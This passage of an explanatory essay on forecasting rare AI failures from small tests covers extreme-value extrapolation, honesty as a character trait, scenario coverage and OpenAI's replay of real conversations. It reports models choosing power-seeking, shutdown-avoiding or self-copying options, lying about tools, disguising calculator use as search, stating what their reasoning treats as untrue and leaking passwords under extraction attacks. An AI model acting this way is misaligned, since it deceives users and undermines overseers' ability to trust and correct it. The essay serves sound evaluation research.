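(The published formula has log n − b, which is a sign error.) The last step converts the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−score)).

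The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in samples. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)). When x is large, this is close to exp(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The theory makes a straight line plausible but doesn't guarantee one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the largest values from a bell curve also approach a Gumbel distribution, even though the bell curve's log S bends steadily downward.

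Suppose that, on the fitted line, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. These two probabilities have scores of −2.63 and −2.22, so a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52. For a million prompts, log n is 13.82, so the score is −(13.82 − 19.52)/(−5.68) ≈ −1.00 and p is about 1 in 15.

| Number of prompts | Score that one prompt in this many reaches | Forecast for the worst prompt | Chance of at least one failure |
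|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.13 percent |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | 1.3 percent |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | 12 percent |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 | 74 percent |

Jones and colleagues make three forecasts from the same line. The first is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among n, which they estimate as the level that one prompt in n reaches. The actual worst prompt exceeds this level about 63 percent of the time.

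The second forecast is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above some threshold. In the example, about 1 prompt in 51,000 produces a failure more than 1 percent of the time, and 1 in 2.4 billion does so more than half the time.

The third is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

To calculate it, the testers draw n elicitation probabilities at random from the test results for common prompts and from the fitted line for rare ones. In the example, the average failure rate is 1.3 in a million, and more than 90 percent of it comes from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would therefore miss most of the risk and find no failures 99.87 percent of the time.

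### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had an AI model write 100,000 prompts per question to draw out the answer. They put the prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the score of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a second experiment, on misaligned choices.

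| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst prompt, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For dangerous information, 72 percent of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error across all the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three on average. Some of these misses matter little, because the experiment included risks far below 1 in a billion, where even a thousandfold error has no practical effect. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude for tests with 100 prompts to 1.3 for tests with 1,000. Anthropic reports that 86 percent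 of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

Underestimates are the more dangerous errors, and the line made fewer of them. It still underestimated the risk from the worst prompt in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence that contains the dangerous information. Testers can calculate this from the model's word probabilities without sampling any answers, but the measure leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. When no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but a later prompt did, the forecasting method predicted this in 75 percent of cases. Even at 100 answers per prompt,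 testing 1,000 prompts requires 100,000 answers.

Angell and colleagues reduced this cost by estimating the elicitation probabilities with importance sampling. They pooled their paraphrases of the StrongREJECT requests, 7,725 prompts in all, and used a random 30 percent to forecast the worst risk among the other 70 percent. If F is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ is:

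1 − Fⁿ

The forecasts were close to the actual results at a range of thresholds, but this was an easy test. The set of new prompts was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and with 25 paraphrases of each request, almost every request had paraphrases in both sets. The experiment therefore shows that testers can forecast the risk of new wordings of familiar requests. Forecasting the risk of new requests would require keeping all the paraphrases of a request in the same set.

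### Forecasts of power-seeking and other misaligned choices

The second experiment by Jones and colleagues tests behavior closer to ethical conduct. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular job, such as sales or medical advice. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. The questions concerned whether the model would gain power, avoid shutdown, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. In one, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyze data on existing policies or create new ones. Creating new policies counts as power-seeking. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model picks the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

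The forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. They were too low about 24 percent of the time, compared with roughly 90 percent for the bell curve. But many of the tests already contained a system prompt under which the model favored the misaligned option, so the developer would not have needed a forecast. In tests without one, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. The forecast share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice was off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

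Jones and colleagues also averaged the model's choices over ten questions of the same type, which is closer to measuring a trait such as power-seeking. For these averages, the line had little or no advantage over the bell curve. Its average error was slightly larger on the probability scale (0.07 versus 0.06) but slightly smaller in orders of magnitude. The method seems more useful for finding the system prompt that makes one particular bad choice likely than for forecasting a general tendency.

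The questions also limit what these results show. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task. Choosing some of the options is weak evidence of misalignment, since a model that would rather draft policies than analyze data is not necessarily seeking power.

### Objections to the method

Ten data points are very few for a forecast that reaches a hundred times beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the resulting error for a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, assuming that the line is exactly straight. The typical error was equivalent to misjudging the number of prompts in deployment by a factor of about 25. In the example above, an error of that size would turn the forecast of 1 in 60 into anything from 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 10. Even the best forecast of this kind from the same ten scores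 would be off by a factor of nearly 10, partly because the worst prompt in deployment depends on luck.

Using more than ten scores makes the line less sensitive to chance, but it also brings in more ordinary prompts, for which the relation may not follow a straight line. The developer can also average the forecasts from several separate tests, although this means running several tests instead of one. When Jones and colleagues did this for the share of dangerous prompts, the average error fell from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude.

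The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real prompts arrive. This helps with ordinary users, but attackers change their prompts when they learn what works. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even two distributions that are almost identical on standard measures of overall difference can have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough.

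The most serious objection is that the test may miss some kinds of failure entirely. Suppose the model in the example also fails half the time on a type of prompt that makes up 1 in 5,000 prompts in real use. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82 percent chance of containing none of this type. In that case, the ten highest scores would not reflect these failures, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be a worst case of 1 in 60 and a 12 percent chance of any failure. But about 20 of those 100,000 prompts would be of this type, and the model would fail on about ten of them.

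No method of fitting the line can solve this problem, because the test doesn't contain the necessary information. Testers can also search for failures deliberately. Jones and colleagues see searching and forecasting as complementary, because a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others if testers look in the wrong place.

### When forecasts are too high or too low

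Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Schwarzer and Niekum explain why by splitting the forecast error into parts:

forecast − actual worst score = rank term + curvature term − missing-type term + remainder

The rank term is positive on average when testers use ten scores, even if the line is perfectly straight. One reason is that the method treats the highest score in a test of 1,000 as a 1-in-1,000 event, when it is closer to a 1-in-1,800 event on average on a logarithmic scale, so the method overestimates how common high scores are. The other reason is that the testers fit log S to the scores and then solve for the score, which makes the forecast rise too quickly when the ten points are scattered. For a deployment 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast matches the score expected for a deployment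 4.6 times larger still.

Depending on the model, the curvature term makes the forecast too high if very high scores are rarer than a straight line implies, or too low if they are more common. The missing-type term applies when deployment contains a rare, risky type of prompt that the test lacks. It always biases the forecast downward and can easily outweigh the rank term.

The rank term did not give developers a safety margin on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with a word from a list of offensive terms. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecasts in the earlier experiments may therefore have been too high partly because an AI model wrote the prompts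 to a single template, which probably made them more uniform than the prompts people send.

Testers can remove the average rank bias without changing the model by adjusting the values of S that they assign to the ten scores. For the test of 44 prompts, this lowers the expected squared error by about a third. It also removes a bias toward caution, so developers who make the correction should add their own safety margin. The correction does not address missing types.

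### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and measure the squared errors. They then adjust the model to reduce those errors. Without constraints, training can reduce the errors by making the model worse. In one run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's risk.

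One experiment applied this method to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model instructed never to reveal a secret password. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password. About 0.3 percent were much stronger attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 contained about three. For passwords that the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly against leaks, or correcting the forecasts afterward, reduced it by a factor of less than 6.

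Direct training lowered the highest leak probability just as much, so a developer who only wants a safer model doesn't need the new method. Its advantage is that it forecasts the remaining risk more accurately. In another experiment, where a program learned to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the forecast error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training.

Results on real prompts were more modest. The first attempts with toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models' replies. A version that keeps the model close to its original behavior left the replies normal and reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 3.2. It improved forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training.

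Training against a risk score may also teach the model to lower the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, 388 replies contained the password, and afterward none did. A similar check would be harder for deception, which a judge can't detect by searching for a single word.

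Developers still have to do some large-scale measurement, because training the method requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests, since the same training then serves all of them. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

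## How many different situations a claim about character needs

A forecast from a small test becomes unreliable when real use includes a type of prompt that the test lacked. Calling a model honest is partly a forecast about such prompts, because it implies that the model will tell the truth in situations unlike the test. Similarly, people who call a friend honest mean that they would trust her with their wallet, even if they have never seen her handle one. A developer who calls a model honest is therefore claiming more than its pass rate shows, since the pass rate only measures how the model behaved in the test.

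*Character and Consistency*, a chapter by the philosopher John Doris, distinguishes stability from consistency, which a claim about character combines. A trait is stable if it appears repeatedly in similar situations. It is consistent if it also appears across widely varying situations, including some that make the right behavior difficult. A thousand trials in which a model admits that it did not finish a task are good evidence of stability but weak evidence that it would tell a customer about a product's flaws. Doris adds that behavior reveals little about character in a situation where nearly everyone behaves the same way. A scenario that every model passes therefore adds little evidence of a trait.

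### What tests of children's honesty found

In the 1920s, most American schools taught character as a set of general traits, on the theory that a child who learned honesty in class would be honest elsewhere. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May of Teachers College in New York tested this theory and published the results between 1928 and 1930. According to Fairchild's (2006) history of the project, the main studies of deceit covered 10,865 pupils, each tested for an average of four hours. The children had chances to cheat in classroom exercises, athletic contests, party games and homework, to steal money or small items, and to lie about having cheated.

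In one method, the researchers copied the pupils' answers, then returned the originals with an answer key so that the pupils could grade themselves. They then compared the originals with the copies to see who had changed answers. In another method, they asked children to solve puzzles with their eyes closed. An honest child had a 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding three times in a row, so the researchers would wrongly accuse only two or three honest children in 10,000.

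Honesty on one kind of test correlated with honesty on another at only about 0.23 on average. If half the children cheat in each of two situations, a correlation of 0.23 means that a child who cheated in the first has about a 62 percent chance of cheating in the second, compared with 38 percent for a child who did not. May argued that habits are specific and carry over only to situations with "elements in common". One such element was how closely adults were watching. Time reported that only 3 percent of 245 pupils at a Manhattan school cheated when teachers watched them so closely that cheating was practically impossible. That figure is weak evidence of how the same pupils would behave with the teacher out of the room, just as results from a test that a model recognizes may be weak evidence of its behavior elsewhere.

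In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed this and later research in *Personality and Assessment*. He consistently found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4 between people's behavior in one situation and in another, as Fleeson recounts in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*. Many psychologists concluded that traits do not exist, although Mischel later complained that they had misread him.

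Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are too noisy to reveal a trait, and that averages over many occasions are stable. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, compares this to students measuring a distance with meter sticks. They sometimes place the sticks too close together and sometimes too far apart, but the errors tend to cancel out over many measurements.

Fleeson's studies support both sides. Participants rated their current behavior several times a day for a few weeks, for example by how extraverted they were being on a scale from 1 to 7. A typical person's behavior varied more from one occasion to the next than average behavior varied from person to person. Yet people's averages for one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages for another. The two weeks probably contained much the same work, classes and friends, so the correlation is evidence that people's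 average behavior is stable across similar situations, but it doesn't show how anyone would behave in a situation they had never faced.

### How many situations make a ranking reliable

Charles Spearman and William Brown had published the formula behind Epstein's argument in 1910. Let r be the average correlation between people's conduct in two situations, and let k be the number of situations in a test. The reliability of the average score is:

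reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

This is the correlation to expect between the averages from two separate sets of k situations. If scores in one situation have a variance of 1, a share r of that variance reflects general differences between people, which carry over to every situation. The remaining 1 − r comes from luck or from effects specific to that situation. Averaging over k situations leaves the general part unchanged and divides the rest by k, so the general share of the variance becomes r / [r + (1 − r)/k], which is the same formula rearranged.

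Solving for k gives the number of situations needed for a reliability of R:

k = [R / (1 − R)] × [(1 − r) / r]

If conduct in two situations correlates at 0.2, a reliability of 0.9 takes (0.9/0.1) × (0.8/0.2) = 9 × 4 = 36 situations.

| Correlation between two situations | Situations for a reliability of 0.8 | For 0.9 | For 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 81 | 171 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 45 |
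| 0.4 | 6 | 14 | 29 |

For rankings, as for failure rates, repeating a situation helps much less than adding a new one. Suppose that two trials of the same situation correlate at 0.5 and two trials of different situations at 0.2. Running 36 situations once each then gives a reliability of 0.9. Running six situations six times each gives 0.76, and running one situation 36 times gives 0.39.

A reliable average still predicts single acts poorly. Its correlation with conduct in one new situation is √(r × R), which is 0.42 for the 36 situations. Adding more situations could not raise this above √0.2, or 0.45. This is why Mischel and Epstein could both be right. The limit matters to a user who wants to know whether the model will be honest with her today.

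Reliability also measures how well a test ranks people or models against one another, not how often any of them fails, so it depends on who else is in the comparison. If 20 models all told the truth in 99.9 percent of situations, no test of ordinary length could rank them reliably, even though they would all be very honest. A test could also rank models perfectly but leave out a rare situation in which all of them lie. If a model passes 36 situations drawn at random from all those that the claim covers, its failure rate across the full set could still be as high as 8 percent under the zero-failure formula. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes the usual 299 trials, each in a different situation.

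### The argument from situations

In the 1990s, the low correlations became the basis of a philosophical argument. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, directed it at the tradition of Aristotle, who held that good character is firm and shows itself even in the hardest circumstances. Doris argues that if people commonly had such traits, they would behave reliably across very different situations, but experiments show that small changes in circumstances greatly alter their behavior. He concludes that people typically lack such traits and instead have "local" ones, such as being helpful in a good mood.

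His opening example is a 1972 experiment in which a woman dropped her papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of 16 callers who had just found a dime in the coin return, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. He also describes Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Milgram asked other people how far they would go themselves, and none expected to pass 300 volts. They thought at most 1 or 2 percent of participants would continue to the maximum of 450 volts, but 65 percent did. Predictions based on people's ordinary decency were therefore too low by a factor of more than 30 in a situation few people had ever faced.

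Some of this evidence has weakened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes that the dime experiment had replication problems, although many other studies found that mood affects helping. It also describes a 2019 study of 219 security camera recordings of public aggression. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of the incidents, far more often than the laboratory experiments would suggest, but on average only about 4 of 16 bystanders intervened.

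Defenders of virtue ethics most often reply that virtue is rare. Plato and Aristotle thought so too, and would have expected an experiment to find most people behaving badly. Doris accepts that a few people may be truly virtuous, but he objects that virtue ethics then loses much of its appeal as a guide to what ordinary people can become. The reply does defend the ideal, but it doesn't help someone who wants to attribute a virtue to a particular person or model. If real honesty is rare, good behavior in a few easy situations is more likely to come from something else.

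Rachana Kamtekar replied in 2004 that Doris had the wrong idea of consistency. She argued that virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately to each situation, guided by practical wisdom. Behavior that looks inconsistent may therefore follow from a person's values and goals. An AI model that gives a doctor the full survival statistics but asks a frightened patient how much she wants to know may be following one principle of honesty. A test that required the same answer in both cases would penalize good judgment. But almost any pattern of behavior fits some set of values, so testers have to state the principle before they see the results.

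In later work, Mischel and his colleagues recorded how children at a summer camp reacted when peers teased or approached them and when adults warned them. Each child had a distinctive pattern of reactions across these situations. A developer could describe a model in the same way, for example by reporting that it admits mistakes in code but flatters people who share their poems. This description is narrower than "honest" and more useful to somebody deciding where to use the model.

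### Whether models act as they say

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) measured altruism in 24 models from nine providers, using three methods borrowed from psychology. The first adapts the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. Models have no comparable reaction times, so they instead sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest. The second consists of 17 dilemmas with two options, such as whether a friend should keep 100 dollars or donate it. Each model answered every dilemma three times. For the third, the models rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 15 statements about altruism.

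All the models associated good words with helping others. On average they chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time, with a range from 48 to 85 percent.

| Measures compared | Correlation across models | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Word associations and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |
| Word associations and self-ratings | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |
| Self-ratings and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

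None of these correlations is statistically significant, but the intervals are too wide to support Andric's conclusion that implicit associations do not predict behavior. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, a study of 24 models would fail to detect it 29 percent of the time, and related models from the same company probably make the effective sample smaller. The number of dilemmas also matters, because averaging over too few makes the score less reliable, which pulls every correlation in the table toward zero. If choices in two dilemmas correlated at 0.2, the average over 17 would have a reliability of 0.81, but at 0.05 it would be only 0.47.

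Andric also reports that models overestimate their altruism by 12 percentage points, a figure that relies on converting their average self-rating of 5.65 to 77.5 percent of the scale. This gap is hard to interpret because a questionnaire rating of 77.5 percent is not a prediction that a model will make the altruistic choice 77.5 percent of the time. The behavior measured is only a one-letter answer advising an imaginary friend. In one dilemma, the friend can wait for help or swim out to a drowning stranger, and the altruistic answer could kill the friend.

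The study is stronger evidence that models make different choices than that their values don't affect those choices. The practical warning against relying on self-reports has broader support, since Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same weak link between stated values and advice in 25 models. But behavior does sometimes carry over between settings, as it did in Anthropic's research on models that learned to cheat during training. Testers therefore have a reason to treat a failure in one situation as a warning about others, though such results don't show that good behavior carries over equally well.

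### Where the comparison with people is weak

A business can turn one model into a tutor, a sales agent or a companion by changing its standing instructions, and the model's conduct may change with them. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models under four setups, ranging from a plain chatbot to one explicitly instructed to help users check its answers. Coders who did not know which setup they were reading scored 180 transcripts. The explicit instructions raised one model's score for helping users check its answers to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. The study averaged 15 transcripts for each combination of model and setup, so it could have missed small effects, but the contrast between these two models is clear. A claim about a model's character therefore has to cover the roles businesses will give it, and testers should vary the role as they vary any other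 part of a situation.

Copies of a model also share its faults, whereas people fail in different situations. Imagine a company with 1,000 human advisers, each of whom gives dishonest advice in a different 1 percent of situations. In any one situation, about ten of them will fail, and a customer can get a second opinion from another adviser. If the company replaces them with 1,000 copies of a model that always fails in the same 1 percent, the average failure rate is unchanged, but every copy fails in those situations. If a test misses those situations, evaluators can find the fault only by testing new situations, not by testing more copies.

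Models are easier than children to test in many situations. Hartshorne and May had about four hours with each child, and a child who has noticed one trap will be wary of the next. A tester can put a model through thousands of situations and start each one from the same state.

### Listing situations and combining their features

Testers can choose situations by listing the features that might affect a model's behavior and varying them systematically. For honesty, they might choose five features: the model's role, who is asking, what makes a lie tempting, how much harm the lie would do, and how easily the user could detect it. If each feature has four possible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

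Software engineers face the same problem and often settle for testing every pair of values. A scenario with five features contains ten pairs, so a small, carefully chosen set of scenarios can cover every pair.

| What the set of scenarios covers | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Every value of each feature | 4 |
| Every combination of two features | 16 |
| Every combination of three | 64 |
| Every combination of four | 256 |
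| Every combination of all five | 1,024 |

The 16 scenarios will reveal that the model always lies when it is a sales agent and the customer is a child. But they include only a quarter of the possible combinations of any three features, so they will probably miss a lie that occurs only when the model also has a sales target. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that most software failures depended on one or two conditions, and none they studied depended on more than six. Language models may not follow this pattern, because a long conversation can combine dozens of conditions.

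A model can respond differently to the same scenario on different runs, so each scenario needs several trials. If a pair of features makes the model lie half the time, one trial has a 50 percent chance of missing the problem, and five trials reduce that to about 3 percent. Running each scenario five times brings the test for pairs to 80 trials. Like any test built for coverage, it does not measure how often the model fails in real use.

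### Estimating what has not appeared yet

However many combinations a test covers, other kinds of failure may remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next trial will show something new:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of trials

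Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and sort the failures by kind, such as inventing a source or hiding a mistake. If six kinds each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is about 6/1,000, or 0.6 percent. This is because, if the testers set aside each trial in turn and compared it with the other 999, six of the 1,000 trials would show a kind of failure not found in the others.

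The estimate is rough, because a count of six could easily have been three or ten. The plausible range is about 0.2 to 1.3 percent. If the trials are a random sample of real use, an estimate of 0.6 percent means that about 6,000 of the next million conversations will contain kinds of failure that the test missed. When no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, but rarer kinds may still exist. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the new failures will be.

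The estimate also depends on how the testers define a kind of failure. If they count flattery about poems and flattery about business plans separately, more kinds will appear exactly once and the estimate will rise, so they should fix the categories before counting. Like a failure rate, the estimate covers only the sorts of situations in the test. If no scenario gave the model the role of a companion, the estimate leaves out any new failures the model might show in that role.

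These methods can't reveal a gap in the list of what testers look for. Vishwarupe and colleagues had coders compare eleven well-known benchmarks with a list of eight qualities that matter when people use a model, such as asking about unclear requests. None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating how uncertain it is. A developer could run all eleven, cover every category in them and still have no evidence about this part of honesty. The Good-Turing estimate wouldn't expose the gap either, because a judge who isn't looking for a failure won't record it even once.

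Selecting harder prompts can further reduce the number of qualities a benchmark covers. The benchmark Arena-Hard consists of prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models in open conversation. The coders found that Chatbot Arena covered four of the eight qualities at least partly, but Arena-Hard covered only one. The list of eight could be incomplete, since it comes from three lines of earlier research. Testers can look for missing qualities in real conversations and ask people who did not write the list, such as nurses or teachers, which failures they would worry about.

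## How test results compare with behavior in deployment

Real conversations can reveal failures that a test didn't look for and show whether its scenarios resemble real use. Kaur shows why the resemblance matters with a hypothetical model that always fails on one kind of prompt and never on any other. If that kind makes up one in a million test prompts, the model has a 99 percent chance of passing all 10,000 trials of a test. But the same kind could make up 99 percent of prompts in real use, where the model would fail almost constantly.

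Real cases are much less extreme, and testers can set a limit if they assume that no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in real use as in the test. Each kind of failure then adds at most w times as much to the failure rate in deployment as it does to the rate in the test, so:

failure rate in deployment ≤ w × failure rate in the test

If 3,000 trials without a failure put the test failure rate below 0.1 percent, and no kind of prompt is more than 20 times as common in deployment as in the test, then the failure rate in deployment is below 2 percent. However, testers seldom know how large this ratio can get, and the calculation can't be used if the test leaves out a kind of prompt that occurs in deployment.

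Kaur's comparison of benchmark prompts with real user queries suggests that w could be large for ordinary use. By two measures of distance, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so testing with both does not represent ordinary use much better than testing with one.

Prompts that look different may have similar failure rates, but a tester who assumes they do has to give a reason. For attacks, w is unknown, and Kaur considers a collection of real attacks a higher priority than larger benchmarks.

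### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can take their scenarios from real use instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. They picked a random point in a recent conversation with the old model, deleted everything after the user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of replies with each kind was the forecast for the new model. After release, they used the same judge on real conversations with that model to check the forecast.

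Eleven of the 20 kinds are banned content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Most of the others are misleading conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate for GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator but presenting it as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
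| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, predicting that the rate would triple. The forecast for the first behavior, which the researchers call calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who relied on it would have thought the behavior had nearly disappeared, when it had become three times as common. The forecasts were also too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of banned content, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

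OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates of misbehavior across 60 forecasts for three models. The rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are more than a hundred times as common as others whichever model people use. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, but using GPT-5.2's rates in place of the forecasts gives 0.87.

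A developer deciding on a release mostly wants to know which kinds of misbehavior will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts, which they made by replaying conversations, with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). Three of the five cases that separate the methods involved extremist content, which the difficult prompts had not drawn from any of the models, so they predicted no change. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate hardly changed, replaying was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

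### What the registered hypotheses showed

Before looking at GPT-5.4's behavior in use, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses:

1. Their forecasts would be better than assuming that every rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2.
2. They would be better than forecasts based on the difficult prompts.
3. No new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in as many as 3 of every 100,000 replies.

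To score a forecast p against K failures in N replies, they used the average penalty per reply:

penalty = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The penalty is low when the forecast makes the observed number of failures likely. Replaying had a lower penalty than reusing last time's rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so the results did not support the first hypothesis. The average depends mostly on two common behaviors. Replaying did much worse on false statements of fact and much better on lying about tools, and its average penalty would have been the lower of the two if false statements were excluded. It is therefore unclear whether replaying improves on last time's rates.

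On the second hypothesis, replaying did better for six of nine kinds of banned content and had a lower average penalty (p = 0.047). That evidence is weak because the researchers changed their method after GPT-5.4's release, though before seeing the outcomes, and corrected errors in both baselines after seeing them. The forecasts registered before release showed no significant advantage over the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). Williams and colleagues say the final result should not count as confirmation.

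The third hypothesis held up. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, a behavior with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average, with a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds of behavior, so the chance that any of them would occur fewer than ten times is at most 5 percent. They also assumed that their automated audit would find every kind that occurred at least ten times. One retrospective case supports this assumption. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it in replayed conversations before the release.

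### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast of a new model's failure rate can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the replay doesn't match the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4 itself. GPT-5.4's replayed and real replies to its own conversations had the same context, so any difference in their failure rates had to come mainly from the replay setup. Any difference between the two replays came from the change in conversations.

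The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the product. If the setup had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the product's, and they have since fixed this.

Agents that use tools are harder to test. An agent working on code may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and if an unreleased model acted on live systems, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one.

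At first the simulated continuation fooled the judge only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge can overlook differences that matter to an agent, but the rates of misbehavior in replayed GPT-5.4 sessions were also close to the real rates.

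Each replay covers only the model's next reply, so it can't show how a user and a model influence each other over the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, using several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Outside testers can use the method with public conversations, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they picked the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, which the judge relies on to detect misleading conduct. Without the reasoning, the average error for such conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

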